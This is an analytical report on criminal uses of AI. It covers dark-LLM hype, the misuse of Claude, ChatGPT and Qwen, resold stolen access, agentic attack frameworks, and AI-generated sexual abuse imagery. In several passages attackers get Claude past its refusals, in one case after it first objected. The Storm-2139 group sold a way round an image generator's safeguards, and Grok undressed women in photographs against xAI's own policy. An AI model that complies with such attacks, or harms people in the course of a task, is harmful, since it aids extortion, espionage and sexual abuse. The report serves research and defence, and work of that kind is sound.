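Secondary sources can treat reports about these services as evidence of harm even when no specific harm is documented. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to write its entries. Its entry *Dark Web AI Clones FraudGPT and WormGPT Fuel Cybercrime* (2024), based on an article about the two chatbots, classifies their use for phishing and malware as leading directly to harm, although its summary identifies no attack or victim. A count of incidents based on the monitor's entries would include this one.

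Finding actual malware doesn't prove that criminals are using it, either. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that used an AI model to write fresh code for each infection, and named it PromptLock. Two days after the announcement, researchers at New York University published a paper about a prototype they had built. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe the two as the same program, though they aren't sure whether criminals had adapted the prototype to make the sample ESET found. The program was also impractical for real attacks, since it had to download an 11-gigabyte model to every infected computer.

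A criminal might use a free chatbot and leave no record of a sale, so a lack of recorded sales doesn't rule out harm. But analysts who claim harm should be able to cite an example of it.

### How DarkBERT became a criminal chatbot

Lists of dark LLMs often include DarkBERT, but the original was a research model, described in *DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and security company S2W trained it on text from the dark web to help people study the dark web. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, S2W used it internally to classify web pages and detect leaked data. It was a version of RoBERTa, a type of model that analyses text and fills in missing words, so it wasn't a chatbot and would have been a poor choice for writing scam emails.

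In late July 2023 a Telegram channel began offering DarkBERT for $110 a month, alongside FraudGPT and two other products. The advertiser claimed to be only a reseller. By August all four offers had disappeared from the channel, and Sancho and Ciancaglini had found no concrete proof that any of the products worked. They thought the advertised DarkBERT probably shared only its name with S2W's model.

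In a conversation with SlashNext, CanadianKingpin12 claimed to have access to S2W's model and supplied a video. Daniel Kelley, who wrote up the conversation for SlashNext on 1 August, speculated that someone had obtained the model by pretending to want it for research, as eSecurity Planet reported. Two days later, Datanami's *From WormGPT to DarkBERT, GenAI Boosting Cybercriminal Capabilities* (2023) noted that it wasn't clear whether the seller had access.

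Other coverage was less careful. The headline of Dark Reading's *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web* described a seller's planned chatbot as existing malware, although the article itself attributed the claims to the seller and explained that one of the planned products shared its name with the Korean model. By October, IT Brew's *Cybercriminals are using AI tools to make phishing easier* (2023) described DarkBERT as another tool circulating on cybercrime forums. Around the same time, Lin's team tried to buy it, and the seller refused.

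Trend Micro later classed DarkBERT as a potential scam, SecurityWeek reported, but the claim kept spreading. In mid-2025, Rapid7's *AI Goes on Offense* named DarkBERT among models "designed specifically for cybercrime", then explained a few paragraphs later that it began as legitimate academic research. *Uncensored LLMs*, a 2026 guide from the security company CybelAngel, still lists it among "high-performing malicious GPTs". CyberShack's *DarkBERT is the most malicious dark web AI* goes furthest, warning consumers that the model can find vulnerable websites, write malware and attack the sites.

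The evidence shows that somebody advertised a product called DarkBERT in 2023 and that somebody claimed to have S2W's model, but not that a customer ever received either one. The claim could spread without anyone lying, except perhaps the seller. Each writer relied on an earlier account and left out some of its doubts, and after a few repetitions the claim had enough sources to look well established.

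### Who benefits from an alarming report?

Security companies often advertise in the same documents that warn of a threat. Rapid7's article ends by promoting an update to one of its products, and Unit 42 advertises its AI security assessment in its article on WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, and its *ROC STAR Report* (2026) combines threat research with a claim that the company's product caught 100% of a set of difficult samples while a leading competitor caught 20%.

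Dupont and his co-authors complain of a long tradition of selling security through "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Their example, though, is a university report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

A commercial motive can also affect how a company interprets ambiguous evidence. Zawya's *Suspected phishing that mimicks WormGPT surfaces on the darknet* reports that the security company Kaspersky had found probable phishing attempts aimed at people looking for WormGPT. A Kaspersky analyst suggested that the attempts might show how popular such tools were among criminals, and the company recommended its own monitoring service. But press coverage alone could have made WormGPT well known enough for phishers to use its name.

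Readers should check reports from companies that sell security products, but a commercial motive isn't enough reason to dismiss them. Sophos and Trend Micro both sell such products, and they produced some of the most sceptical studies of the cybercrime forums.

Sellers get free advertising from the coverage. SOCRadar found that someone was promoting Evil-GPT as the best alternative to WormGPT the day after WormGPT closed. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a more ambitious operation connected with the WormGPT name. It claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they treat with suspicion. On one forum that Dupont's team studied, a user had seen news about GhostGPT "everywhere" but couldn't find it, and asked whether it existed. The process can become circular, because coverage creates demand for a product, opportunists advertise something under its name, and researchers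 count the new adverts.

**AI developers** have mixed incentives. Publishing a few cases of misuse makes a developer look vigilant, especially if each ends with a ban, but publishing every case might make its model look dangerous. Developers can also report useful negative findings that nobody else could, though outsiders can't verify them. For example, Google reported that it had not observed direct attacks on its frontier models by the most persistent government-backed hacking groups.

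**Government agencies** mainly want people to take precautions. SIDN, which manages the Dutch .nl domain, passes on advice from the FBI and a Dutch security agency in *Internet crooks and hackers using AI to aid malicious activities*. The article also states as fact that criminals have access to WormGPT and FraudGPT, which it describes as trained specifically for attacks. The basic precautions are worth taking either way, so an agency loses little if the example is wrong. Such an error can still mislead people trying to work out what dark LLMs have done.

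### Is there a surge?

Cynthia Kaiser, who runs ransomware research at Halcyon and used to be a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference in June 2026 that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Halcyon had analysed 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five markets. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence*, a security company's guide that also promotes its services, reports more than 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months.

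The sceptical studies seem to describe a different market. In 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that generative AI had not disrupted the criminal underground the way it had disrupted the technology industry. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published that November, examined four forums and found widespread scepticism. A year later, Sophos found only three new criminal chatbots, compared with ten in the first study. The download link for one didn't work, and a forum user dismissed another as no different from ordinary ChatGPT.

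The numbers are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halcyon, as reported by Muncaster | Posts about AI-powered crime tools on 102 channels, forums and markets | 38 in December 2025, 1,486 in February 2026 |
| Flashpoint | AI-related posts across underground sources | Over 2.6 million in five months |
| Sophos | Posts about GPTs or LLMs on one Russian-language forum | Under 150 in the year to late 2024 |
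| Hughes and colleagues | Threads mentioning WormGPT | Fewer than 25 at any time |

Halcyon's figure is a growth rate, and a fast-growing total can still be small. Its February total averages about 15 posts for each channel, forum or market. Flashpoint's total also looks less dramatic when divided among the more than 100,000 sources it tracks, at an average of about five posts per source a month. The Sophos figure, by contrast, shows how little attention AI was getting relative to other subjects. The same Russian-language forum had more than 1,000 posts about cryptocurrency that year.

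Kaiser said that most of what is for sale is jailbroken services and stolen accounts, with prices starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT login. A rise in posts offering these could reflect growing demand for ordinary AI rather than better criminal AI. Sophos had already found more AI-related posts on an English-language forum than on the Russian ones, but most of those posts were about jailbreaks, tutorials and stolen accounts.

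Repeated adverts on Telegram inflate the totals further. Kaiser described bots that run sales there automatically, and Flashpoint reports heavy spamming of adverts, so a single seller can account for many posts. Muncaster doesn't explain whether Halcyon removed duplicates or watched the same channels in both months. If Halcyon added channels between December and February, some of the increase came from monitoring more channels.

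Still, some of the surge is probably real. The Sophos count ended a year before Halcyon's began, and Hughes and colleagues independently found a rapid rise in mentions of Claude in early 2026. Sophos now calls AI a prominent topic on the forums, although it thinks only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their tools.

Trend Micro has changed its tone even more. Ciancaglini and Sancho open their 2026 report by saying that criminal AI has moved "from experimentation to industrialization". But they also report fewer new brands, find no criminal group running a model it built itself, and doubt that malware that uses an AI model to generate code will become mainstream. Much of the alarm in the opening concerns deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), which have become cheap and easy to make. A reader interested only in chatbots could easily think the opening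 is about them.

The surge and the scepticism are therefore compatible. Trade in access to AI seems to have grown quickly in early 2026, while dark LLMs remained a small and unreliable part of it. Rapid7 roughly agrees, describing real demand in a volatile market full of hype.

### The case for early warning

When criticized for rarely showing any victims, security companies can reasonably reply that someone who receives a scam email can't tell which chatbot wrote it. Flashpoint adds that criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines, where neither developers nor forum researchers can see them. If companies waited for proof that a particular dark LLM had harmed a particular person, they might wait for years while people lost money.

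They also see it as their job to warn customers before an attack becomes common. Kelley admitted in 2023 that the true impact of the new chatbots was hard to gauge, but he thought it "reasonable to expect that they will lower the barriers for aspiring cybercriminals" (Security Boulevard, *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon*, 2023). His forecast is honest because he separated what he knew from what he expected. Sophos (2023) went further and built its own system for generating fraudulent websites, more advanced than anything it had seen criminals use, to prepare defences in advance.

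Adverts could be useful for this purpose if researchers counted them consistently. Dupont told Help Net Security that defenders could track the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. He reasons that sellers are unlikely to hide this, because it gives them an advantage over competitors. But they are likely to exaggerate it for the same reason. Sophos found a seller promoting an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool, by advertising a new connection to Claude that seemed to add convenience rather than new abilities. Regular test purchases would show how much of any increase in AI claims was only marketing.

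How much evidence a warning needs depends on how someone plans to use it. A firm can start phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details on the basis of a weak warning, because a call takes little effort and also stops scams written without AI. Restricting the publication of jailbreaks or uncensored models requires better evidence, since it would also affect novelists and researchers. Nobody can work out from a count of adverts how many people criminals have defrauded with the help of a published jailbreak or model.

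## How much AI-assisted crime uses mainstream or open-weight models instead?

The best-documented crimes committed with AI mostly involve Claude, ChatGPT or an ordinary open-weight model rather than a dark LLM. Nobody has measured what share of AI-assisted crime involves each kind of model, and the evidence is skewed because Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the misuse they find, while the operators of services like Kriminal don't.

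The cases also differ in whether criminals bypassed safeguards. Some did, while others made requests too ordinary to trigger them, and people who run an open-weight model themselves may face no safeguards at all. Jailbreaking is to blame only where a criminal needed something the model would otherwise have refused.

### Cases with victims

Anthropic described the clearest criminal case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. Someone used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal had to get past Claude's safeguards to do this. They threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000, and used Claude to analyse stolen financial records to help set the ransoms. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and the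 ransom demands don't show how much they lost.

The Chinese state-sponsored spying operation Anthropic disclosed that November also depended on bypassing Claude's safeguards. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including work on the attempts that failed.

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing research by the Israeli company Gambit Security, that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including the tax authority and the national electoral institute. Claude objected at first but later complied, so this was another bypass of a mainstream model's safeguards. The electoral institute said it had found no sign of a breach, so there is some doubt about how far the hacker got.

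The published accounts don't trace any of these three bypasses to a jailbreak that someone else had posted. The attackers were persistent and had a plan, and they seem to have persuaded Claude themselves. This slightly helps the case of Pliny and others who publish jailbreaks, though an attacker who had started from a public example would have had no reason to say so.

In other cases the requests didn't trigger safeguards. Anthropic's August report also covers North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies under false identities, earning money for their government. They used it to write applications, prepare for interviews and do their daily work. An honest employee might ask for the same help. According to Anthropic, some of them couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. In June 2025 the US Justice Department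 announced that North Korean workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies, but that count isn't limited to workers who used AI.

In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking malware developers but supplied ordinary pieces of code that they could also use in malware. OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given attackers new abilities. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them.

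Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes the best-known case involving an open-weight model. Hackers from Russian military intelligence sent Ukrainian targets a program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. It prompted Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, for commands that would gather documents and information about the computer, then ran them. System administrators use similar commands every day, so the requests contained little that would trigger a refusal. The hackers used Qwen through an online host, which could have cut off their access.

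Companies chose which of these cases to publish, so the share that involved bypassed safeguards, rather than safeguards that were never triggered, can't be generalized to all AI-assisted crime. If anything, these cases probably overrepresent bypasses, because a company looking for misuse will notice a user who argues with its model about hacking sooner than one who asks for help with a job application.

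### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can use Claude or ChatGPT without opening an account. Some sellers offer stolen logins. Others sell the use of stolen API keys, the long passwords that identify paying businesses to the developer's servers. Thieves find these keys in carelessly published code or in cloud accounts they have broken into. A reseller can put many keys behind one address, so buyers send their requests there and never see whose key they are using.

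The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after finding attackers who had stolen cloud credentials to use the AI models they gave access to. It calculated that an attack could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day. Trellix found much lower prices on criminal forums, starting at 50 cents for a hijacked Claude login.

Stolen access is a different product from a dark LLM, although reports on criminal AI often count the two together:

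| | Stolen or resold access | Dark LLM subscription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the buyer gets | A well-known commercial model | A chatbot under the seller's brand, often on a model the seller hides |
| What the seller adds | A lower price and somebody else's name on the account | A hidden system prompt and a promise of no rules |
| Refusals | Usually still in place | Weakened or absent, if the seller is honest |
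| Who pays for the computing | Often the theft victim | The seller, unless the seller also uses stolen access |
| What ends it | The owner notices the bill, or the developer closes the account | A closed account, a lost server or a vanished seller |

A buyer of resold access still faces the model's refusals and filters, but the reseller makes it harder for the developer to ban people. If Anthropic closes the account, the customer loses only a few dollars and can move to another one.

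Many buyers of resold access may plan no crime beyond the purchase itself. Some people in China, for example, use resellers because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services there. Other buyers just want a discount. The size of the resale trade is therefore a poor guide to the amount of AI-assisted crime. Buyers of stolen access do still harm the person who pays the bill, and they can't use Hartford's argument from ownership because the account belongs to someone else.

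The two products can overlap. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had resold stolen access to its AI services along with software for getting past the safeguards. Customers used the package largely to make sexual images.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes the rise to attackers adopting "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a series of hacking steps with little human direction. Security professionals designed these frameworks for red teaming. The NCSC found attackers running them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

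None of the six frameworks the agency named is a dark LLM. A criminal who combines one of them with an open-weight model has a far more capable tool than the chatbots sold as WormGPT, because the framework acts on the model's output, checks the result and tries again.

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks. The agents did change the speed, cost and persistence of attacks. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that might have sat unnoticed for years. Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later activity, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

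Amazon's security team had described the same pattern in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The criminal relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords rather than software flaws, and tended to move on when a target was better defended.

It is often unclear whether the model used in such an attack had any safeguards to get past. An open-weight model may have had its refusals removed, but an intact model might also help, because a hired security tester and an intruder make the same requests and differ only in whether the network's owner has consented.

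#### How firmly the attacks are tied to AI

The NCSC's evidence comes from incidents that organisations reported to it, and an incident handler co-wrote its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to recognise at present. So the link to AI is probably sound, but the "marked rise" is hard to assess without a count.

The FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI, on the orders of the Trump administration.) The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports it had received. Its strongest evidence concerns ARTEX, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, because the word "artex"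 sometimes appears in file names or in the label the attacker's software sends to a server. That is close to a signature, although an attacker can change it.

Its more general signs of AI are weaker evidence. They include very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords, but conventional automated tools are fast too. Even a clear trace of ARTEX wouldn't show which model was running it, or whether the attacker had paid for that model, stolen access to it or downloaded it.

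*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau named no victims and announced no arrests or charges. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. One victim is publicly known, however, as attackers reportedly used ARTEX in an October intrusion at the European Commission, according to Martin.

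Japan has the best figures, but their link to AI is the weakest. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which published preliminary monthly figures for unauthorised access. It received 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 a day in September to more than 50. The breaches since April exposed some 260 million records, about twice Japan's population, so many people must have appeared in several breaches.

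The commission's table doesn't record whether the attackers used AI. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged on 26 October that attackers had probably used AI to survey targets and break in. The office described intruders who searched Japanese web systems exhaustively, then found the databases and took personal data quickly. This resembles what the NCSC saw, but the office was judging a wave of attacks, not each of the 830 reports. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) goes slightly further in its opening, where it describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", though it later says they are only "thought to be".

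Some of the October jump may not reflect new attacks. A company and its contractor can both report the same event, and one intrusion at a cloud provider can affect many companies. The government also issued public warnings between 6 and 9 October, which probably led some firms to look for breaches they had missed. But these effects seem unlikely to explain a fivefold rise on their own, especially since reports had been climbing every month since June.

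Hughes and colleagues collected their forum data before this rise, so their finding that beginners got little from AI may already be out of date for attackers who use these frameworks.

### What AI adds to fraud

Fraud is harder to study from the outside than hacking because a well-written letter contains no identifying trace like "artex". Controlled experiments are a better guide to what AI contributes to fraud.

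Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the most useful one, published in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. They built a system on mainstream models, chiefly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that searched for public information about each target and wrote a personal email. Then they divided 101 participants into four groups and counted who clicked the link:

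| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody in particular (generic phishing) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a human correcting it | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful. The comparison with generic phishing is much more reliable. AI matched the experts and did more than four times as well as generic phishing, without the hours of research that tailoring normally takes. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

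These results look very different from those of Lin and colleagues, whose participants spotted emails from 2023 dark LLMs slightly more often than older emails written by humans. The models had since improved, and the later emails were personalized. The better results also came from ordinary commercial models, which gives fraudsters another reason not to use a dark LLM.

Later tests outside the laboratory found smaller effects. In September 2025 Reuters, working with Heiding, got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people, often with little persuasion, and sent some of them to 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked. Reuters had no comparison group, so the test shows that the emails worked on some people but not that AI made them more effective. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, compared an AI agent with its own human specialists. The agent's emails were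 31% less effective than the humans' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in this result, but it also published results from the years when its AI did worse.

A click is still not a loss, and none of these experiments tested whether anyone would go on to pay.

Official figures count real losses but seldom show what caused them. In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted roughly 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or around 4% of the nearly $21 billion reported in total. But that share depends on victims recognising AI and mentioning it. Someone who sees an odd video of a celebrity recommending an investment may well do so, but someone who pays a false invoice probably won't suspect that a chatbot was involved. The true share could be much higher, though some victims may also blame AI wrongly.

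Much of the AI-assisted crime that victims recognise doesn't involve a chatbot. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. People often cite the case in discussions of criminal AI, but it had no known connection to a jailbreak or an uncensored LLM. There are no official figures that separate losses caused by dark LLMs from those caused by ordinary chatbots, and such figures would probably be hard to produce.

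### Removing hacking material from training

If criminals increasingly use open-weight models, refusals will protect fewer people, since anyone can remove the refusals from these models. Developers could instead try to release a model that is worse at the dangerous task. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026 and released with open weights in early November.

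Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than its last one.

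The small effect isn't surprising. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports large gains in programming. The new model is also K3 with much further training, so the cuts presumably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge that is rarer and more separate from everyday skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training small models from scratch. Extensive further training on the subject failed to give the models this knowledge, and filtering barely reduced their general abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so a determined attacker with documents or a search tool could get around the filtering.

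A jailbreak or refusal removal can get around a refusal, but neither can supply knowledge the model lacks. That gap hardly affects the novelist, but honest security testers lose the same ability as the intruders and can't get it back by arguing with the model. A tester who meets a refusal at least knows that the model declined, while one whose model misses a flaw may assume that the flaw isn't there.

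The effect of Moonshot's restraint also depends on what its competitors release. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the stronger model could download that one instead.

Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro is a serious hacking tool. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated company networks and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. In July AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same.

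K3.1 Pro can't have started the autumn rise, because attackers couldn't download it until November. Weaker models were already enough for attacks on organisations that had left keys exposed and systems unprotected. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and those precautions work the same way whichever model the attacker uses.

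## How are uncensored models used to make sexual abuse imagery?

A sexual image of a real person can do harm as soon as somebody shares it, and arguably before, whereas a scam letter does harm only once somebody believes it. The person who makes the image needs no programming skill, accomplices or bank account for receiving money. Offenders seem to have had much more success with image models than with dark LLMs, and the victims of the images are easier to identify.

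The law separates this imagery into two categories. *Child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) shows the sexual abuse of a child, and in many countries the term covers realistic generated pictures. *Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Consent is irrelevant to CSAM because a child can't give it, and a faked sexual image of a real 15-year-old falls into both categories.

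### Why downloadable image models matter here

Most of this imagery comes from image models, which generate or alter pictures, rather than from LLMs. As with LLMs, once people can download an image model, its developer loses control of it, and only the user sees the requests and results.

Users can also train a downloaded model a little further on photographs of a particular person, after which it can generate images of that person in scenes that never happened. Illustrators use the same technique to keep a character consistent across drawings, so banning it would stop a lot of innocent work.

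Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 of these adapted models that depicted identifiable people, publicly available on two large hosting sites. The people ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of these women had consented.

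For ethical reasons, the researchers judged each model by its name, tags and description rather than generating pictures with it. Many models had sexual tags even though the hosts' rules forbade sexual images of real people. Other uploaders presumably left such tags off to avoid trouble. Downloads also don't measure how many images people made, since one person might never use the file and another might make thousands of pictures with it. The 15 million downloads therefore show a large demand for likenesses of real people, but not how much of that demand was sexual. The count also excludes models that people trade privately.

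The site that hosted most of these models banned likenesses of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users had saved copies, and 404 Media reported two months later that more than 5,000 of the models had reappeared on another site. 10a Labs found that copies of uncensored LLMs also still existed after the account that had posted them was gone.

Offenders often make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with offline models trained on real abuse material, according to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual survey of cybercrime. Hosting sites can't legally identify such models by testing whether they produce CSAM, because producing it is a crime even for a tester. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes a way to detect this kind of training without generating anything, and reports experiments on legal material. Such a check could keep abusive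 models off public sites, but it can't stop offenders from passing copies to each other.

### What the CSAM figures count

Most published figures come from two charities. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), in Britain, finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Its analysts count the individual images and videos they have viewed and judged illegal under UK law. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), in the United States, runs the CyberTipline, where American companies must report suspected abuse they become aware of. Its main figures are counts of reports, each of which can contain many files or none.

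IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. That was only 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), but analysts found 3,443 videos, compared with 13 the year before. The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 to 4,586.

Still images then rose sharply. The news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) gives an IWF count of 6,310 for the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, this comparison makes the longer trend look steeper than it is, but at that rate 2026 would still end far above 2024. The count excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

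The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) says that reports to the IWF containing realistic AI-generated CSAM rose from 193 to 491 in 2025. AI-generated CSAM therefore grew by 14%, 154% or 26,385% that year, depending on whether one counts all items, reports or only videos. All three figures are correct, and a journalist or campaigner can choose among them.

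AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the charity recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. That share is hard to reconcile with Europol's statement that AI tools have "multiplied the volume of CSAM available online", but it is probably too low. Analysts say they often recognise an image as AI-generated only because they already know the victim it depicts, so they may have counted others as photographs. The AI-generated images were more often in the most severe legal category than the rest (23% against 15%), but also more often in the least severe (64% against 50%). Among the AI-generated videos, 65% were in the most severe category.

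NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a much larger number, 1.5 million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. But 1.1 million of these came from Amazon and contained nothing that police could act on. According to a Bloomberg investigation discussed by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, all of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 concerned known images of real victims, which Amazon had found by automatically scanning training data for its AI models. None of the images were AI-generated.

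Of the remaining reports, about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned people who had tried to make it by uploading a file with written instructions, and 145,000 concerned people who had used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without written instructions. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines these as more than 182,000 reports of "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, though it isn't clear what the people in the largest group were trying to do. A further 133,000 reports had too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

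The most reliable of these figures, 7,000, is about half a percent of the headline total. The true number of reports about generated CSAM is surely higher, since companies are bad at recognising it. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

Europol publishes no total for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It describes one large case, a subscription business whose members exchanged advice on making the material and avoiding detection. In 2024, Danish police arrested the man who ran it, and coordinated action in 19 countries followed.

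| Source | What it counts | Figure | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IWF | AI-generated images and videos that analysts judged realistic and illegal | 8,029 in 2025 | Misses whatever analysts didn't find or took for a photograph |
| IWF half-year count | Still images only | 6,310 in January to June 2026 | Leaves out videos |
| NCMEC | Reports connected with AI | 1.5 million in 2025 | 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of training data |
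| NCMEC | Files that staff labelled AI-generated | Over 158,000 from 2023 to 2025 | Covers only files that someone reported |
| Europol | People in one investigation | 273 suspects, 25 arrests, about 1,500 members | One case |

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless. IWF might find an image that three companies have also reported to NCMEC and that police later seize from a suspect, so one image could appear in every row. The rows also count different things, such as images and suspects, and cover different periods.

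None of the figures shows how many children offenders have depicted. Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, repeats an estimate of at least 1.2 million. It appears to be a projection from surveys of children in 11 countries, done for UNICEF. Surveys can find victims who never report anything, but they depend on what children know and how they understand the question. In Britain, under-18s can ask for help in blocking sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 requests in the first half of 2026 about images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes didn't involve AI.

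### Sexual images of adults

Nobody counts NCII the way IWF counts CSAM, partly because an analyst can't tell from a picture whether an adult agreed to it. The evidence comes from studies of particular sites and a few well-documented cases. Two of these cases involved models on company servers rather than downloaded ones, and they failed in opposite ways.

#### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for the group it sued in December 2024 over stolen access to its AI services. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' login details that had leaked onto public websites, used them to get into accounts with access to an image generator, and altered what the service could do. Some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold it at different prices, and the buyers made the pictures, many of which were sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft left the celebrities' names,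 the images and the prompts out of its court filings.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then began guessing online who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two members in the United States, but it didn't name them in case there were criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

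This case comes closest to what critics of jailbreaking fear. The safeguards worked well enough that people who couldn't have devised a way past them paid the group for one. But Microsoft could trace the stolen accounts, cancel them and take the group to court. It couldn't have done any of this if the customers had used a downloaded model.

#### Grok on X

Grok users had little reason to try a jailbreak, because Grok carried out plain requests for sexualised depictions of real people. In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a feature on X, the social network it is part of, that let anyone alter a posted photograph by writing a public reply. People used it to undress women in pictures the women had posted themselves. xAI's published policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people.

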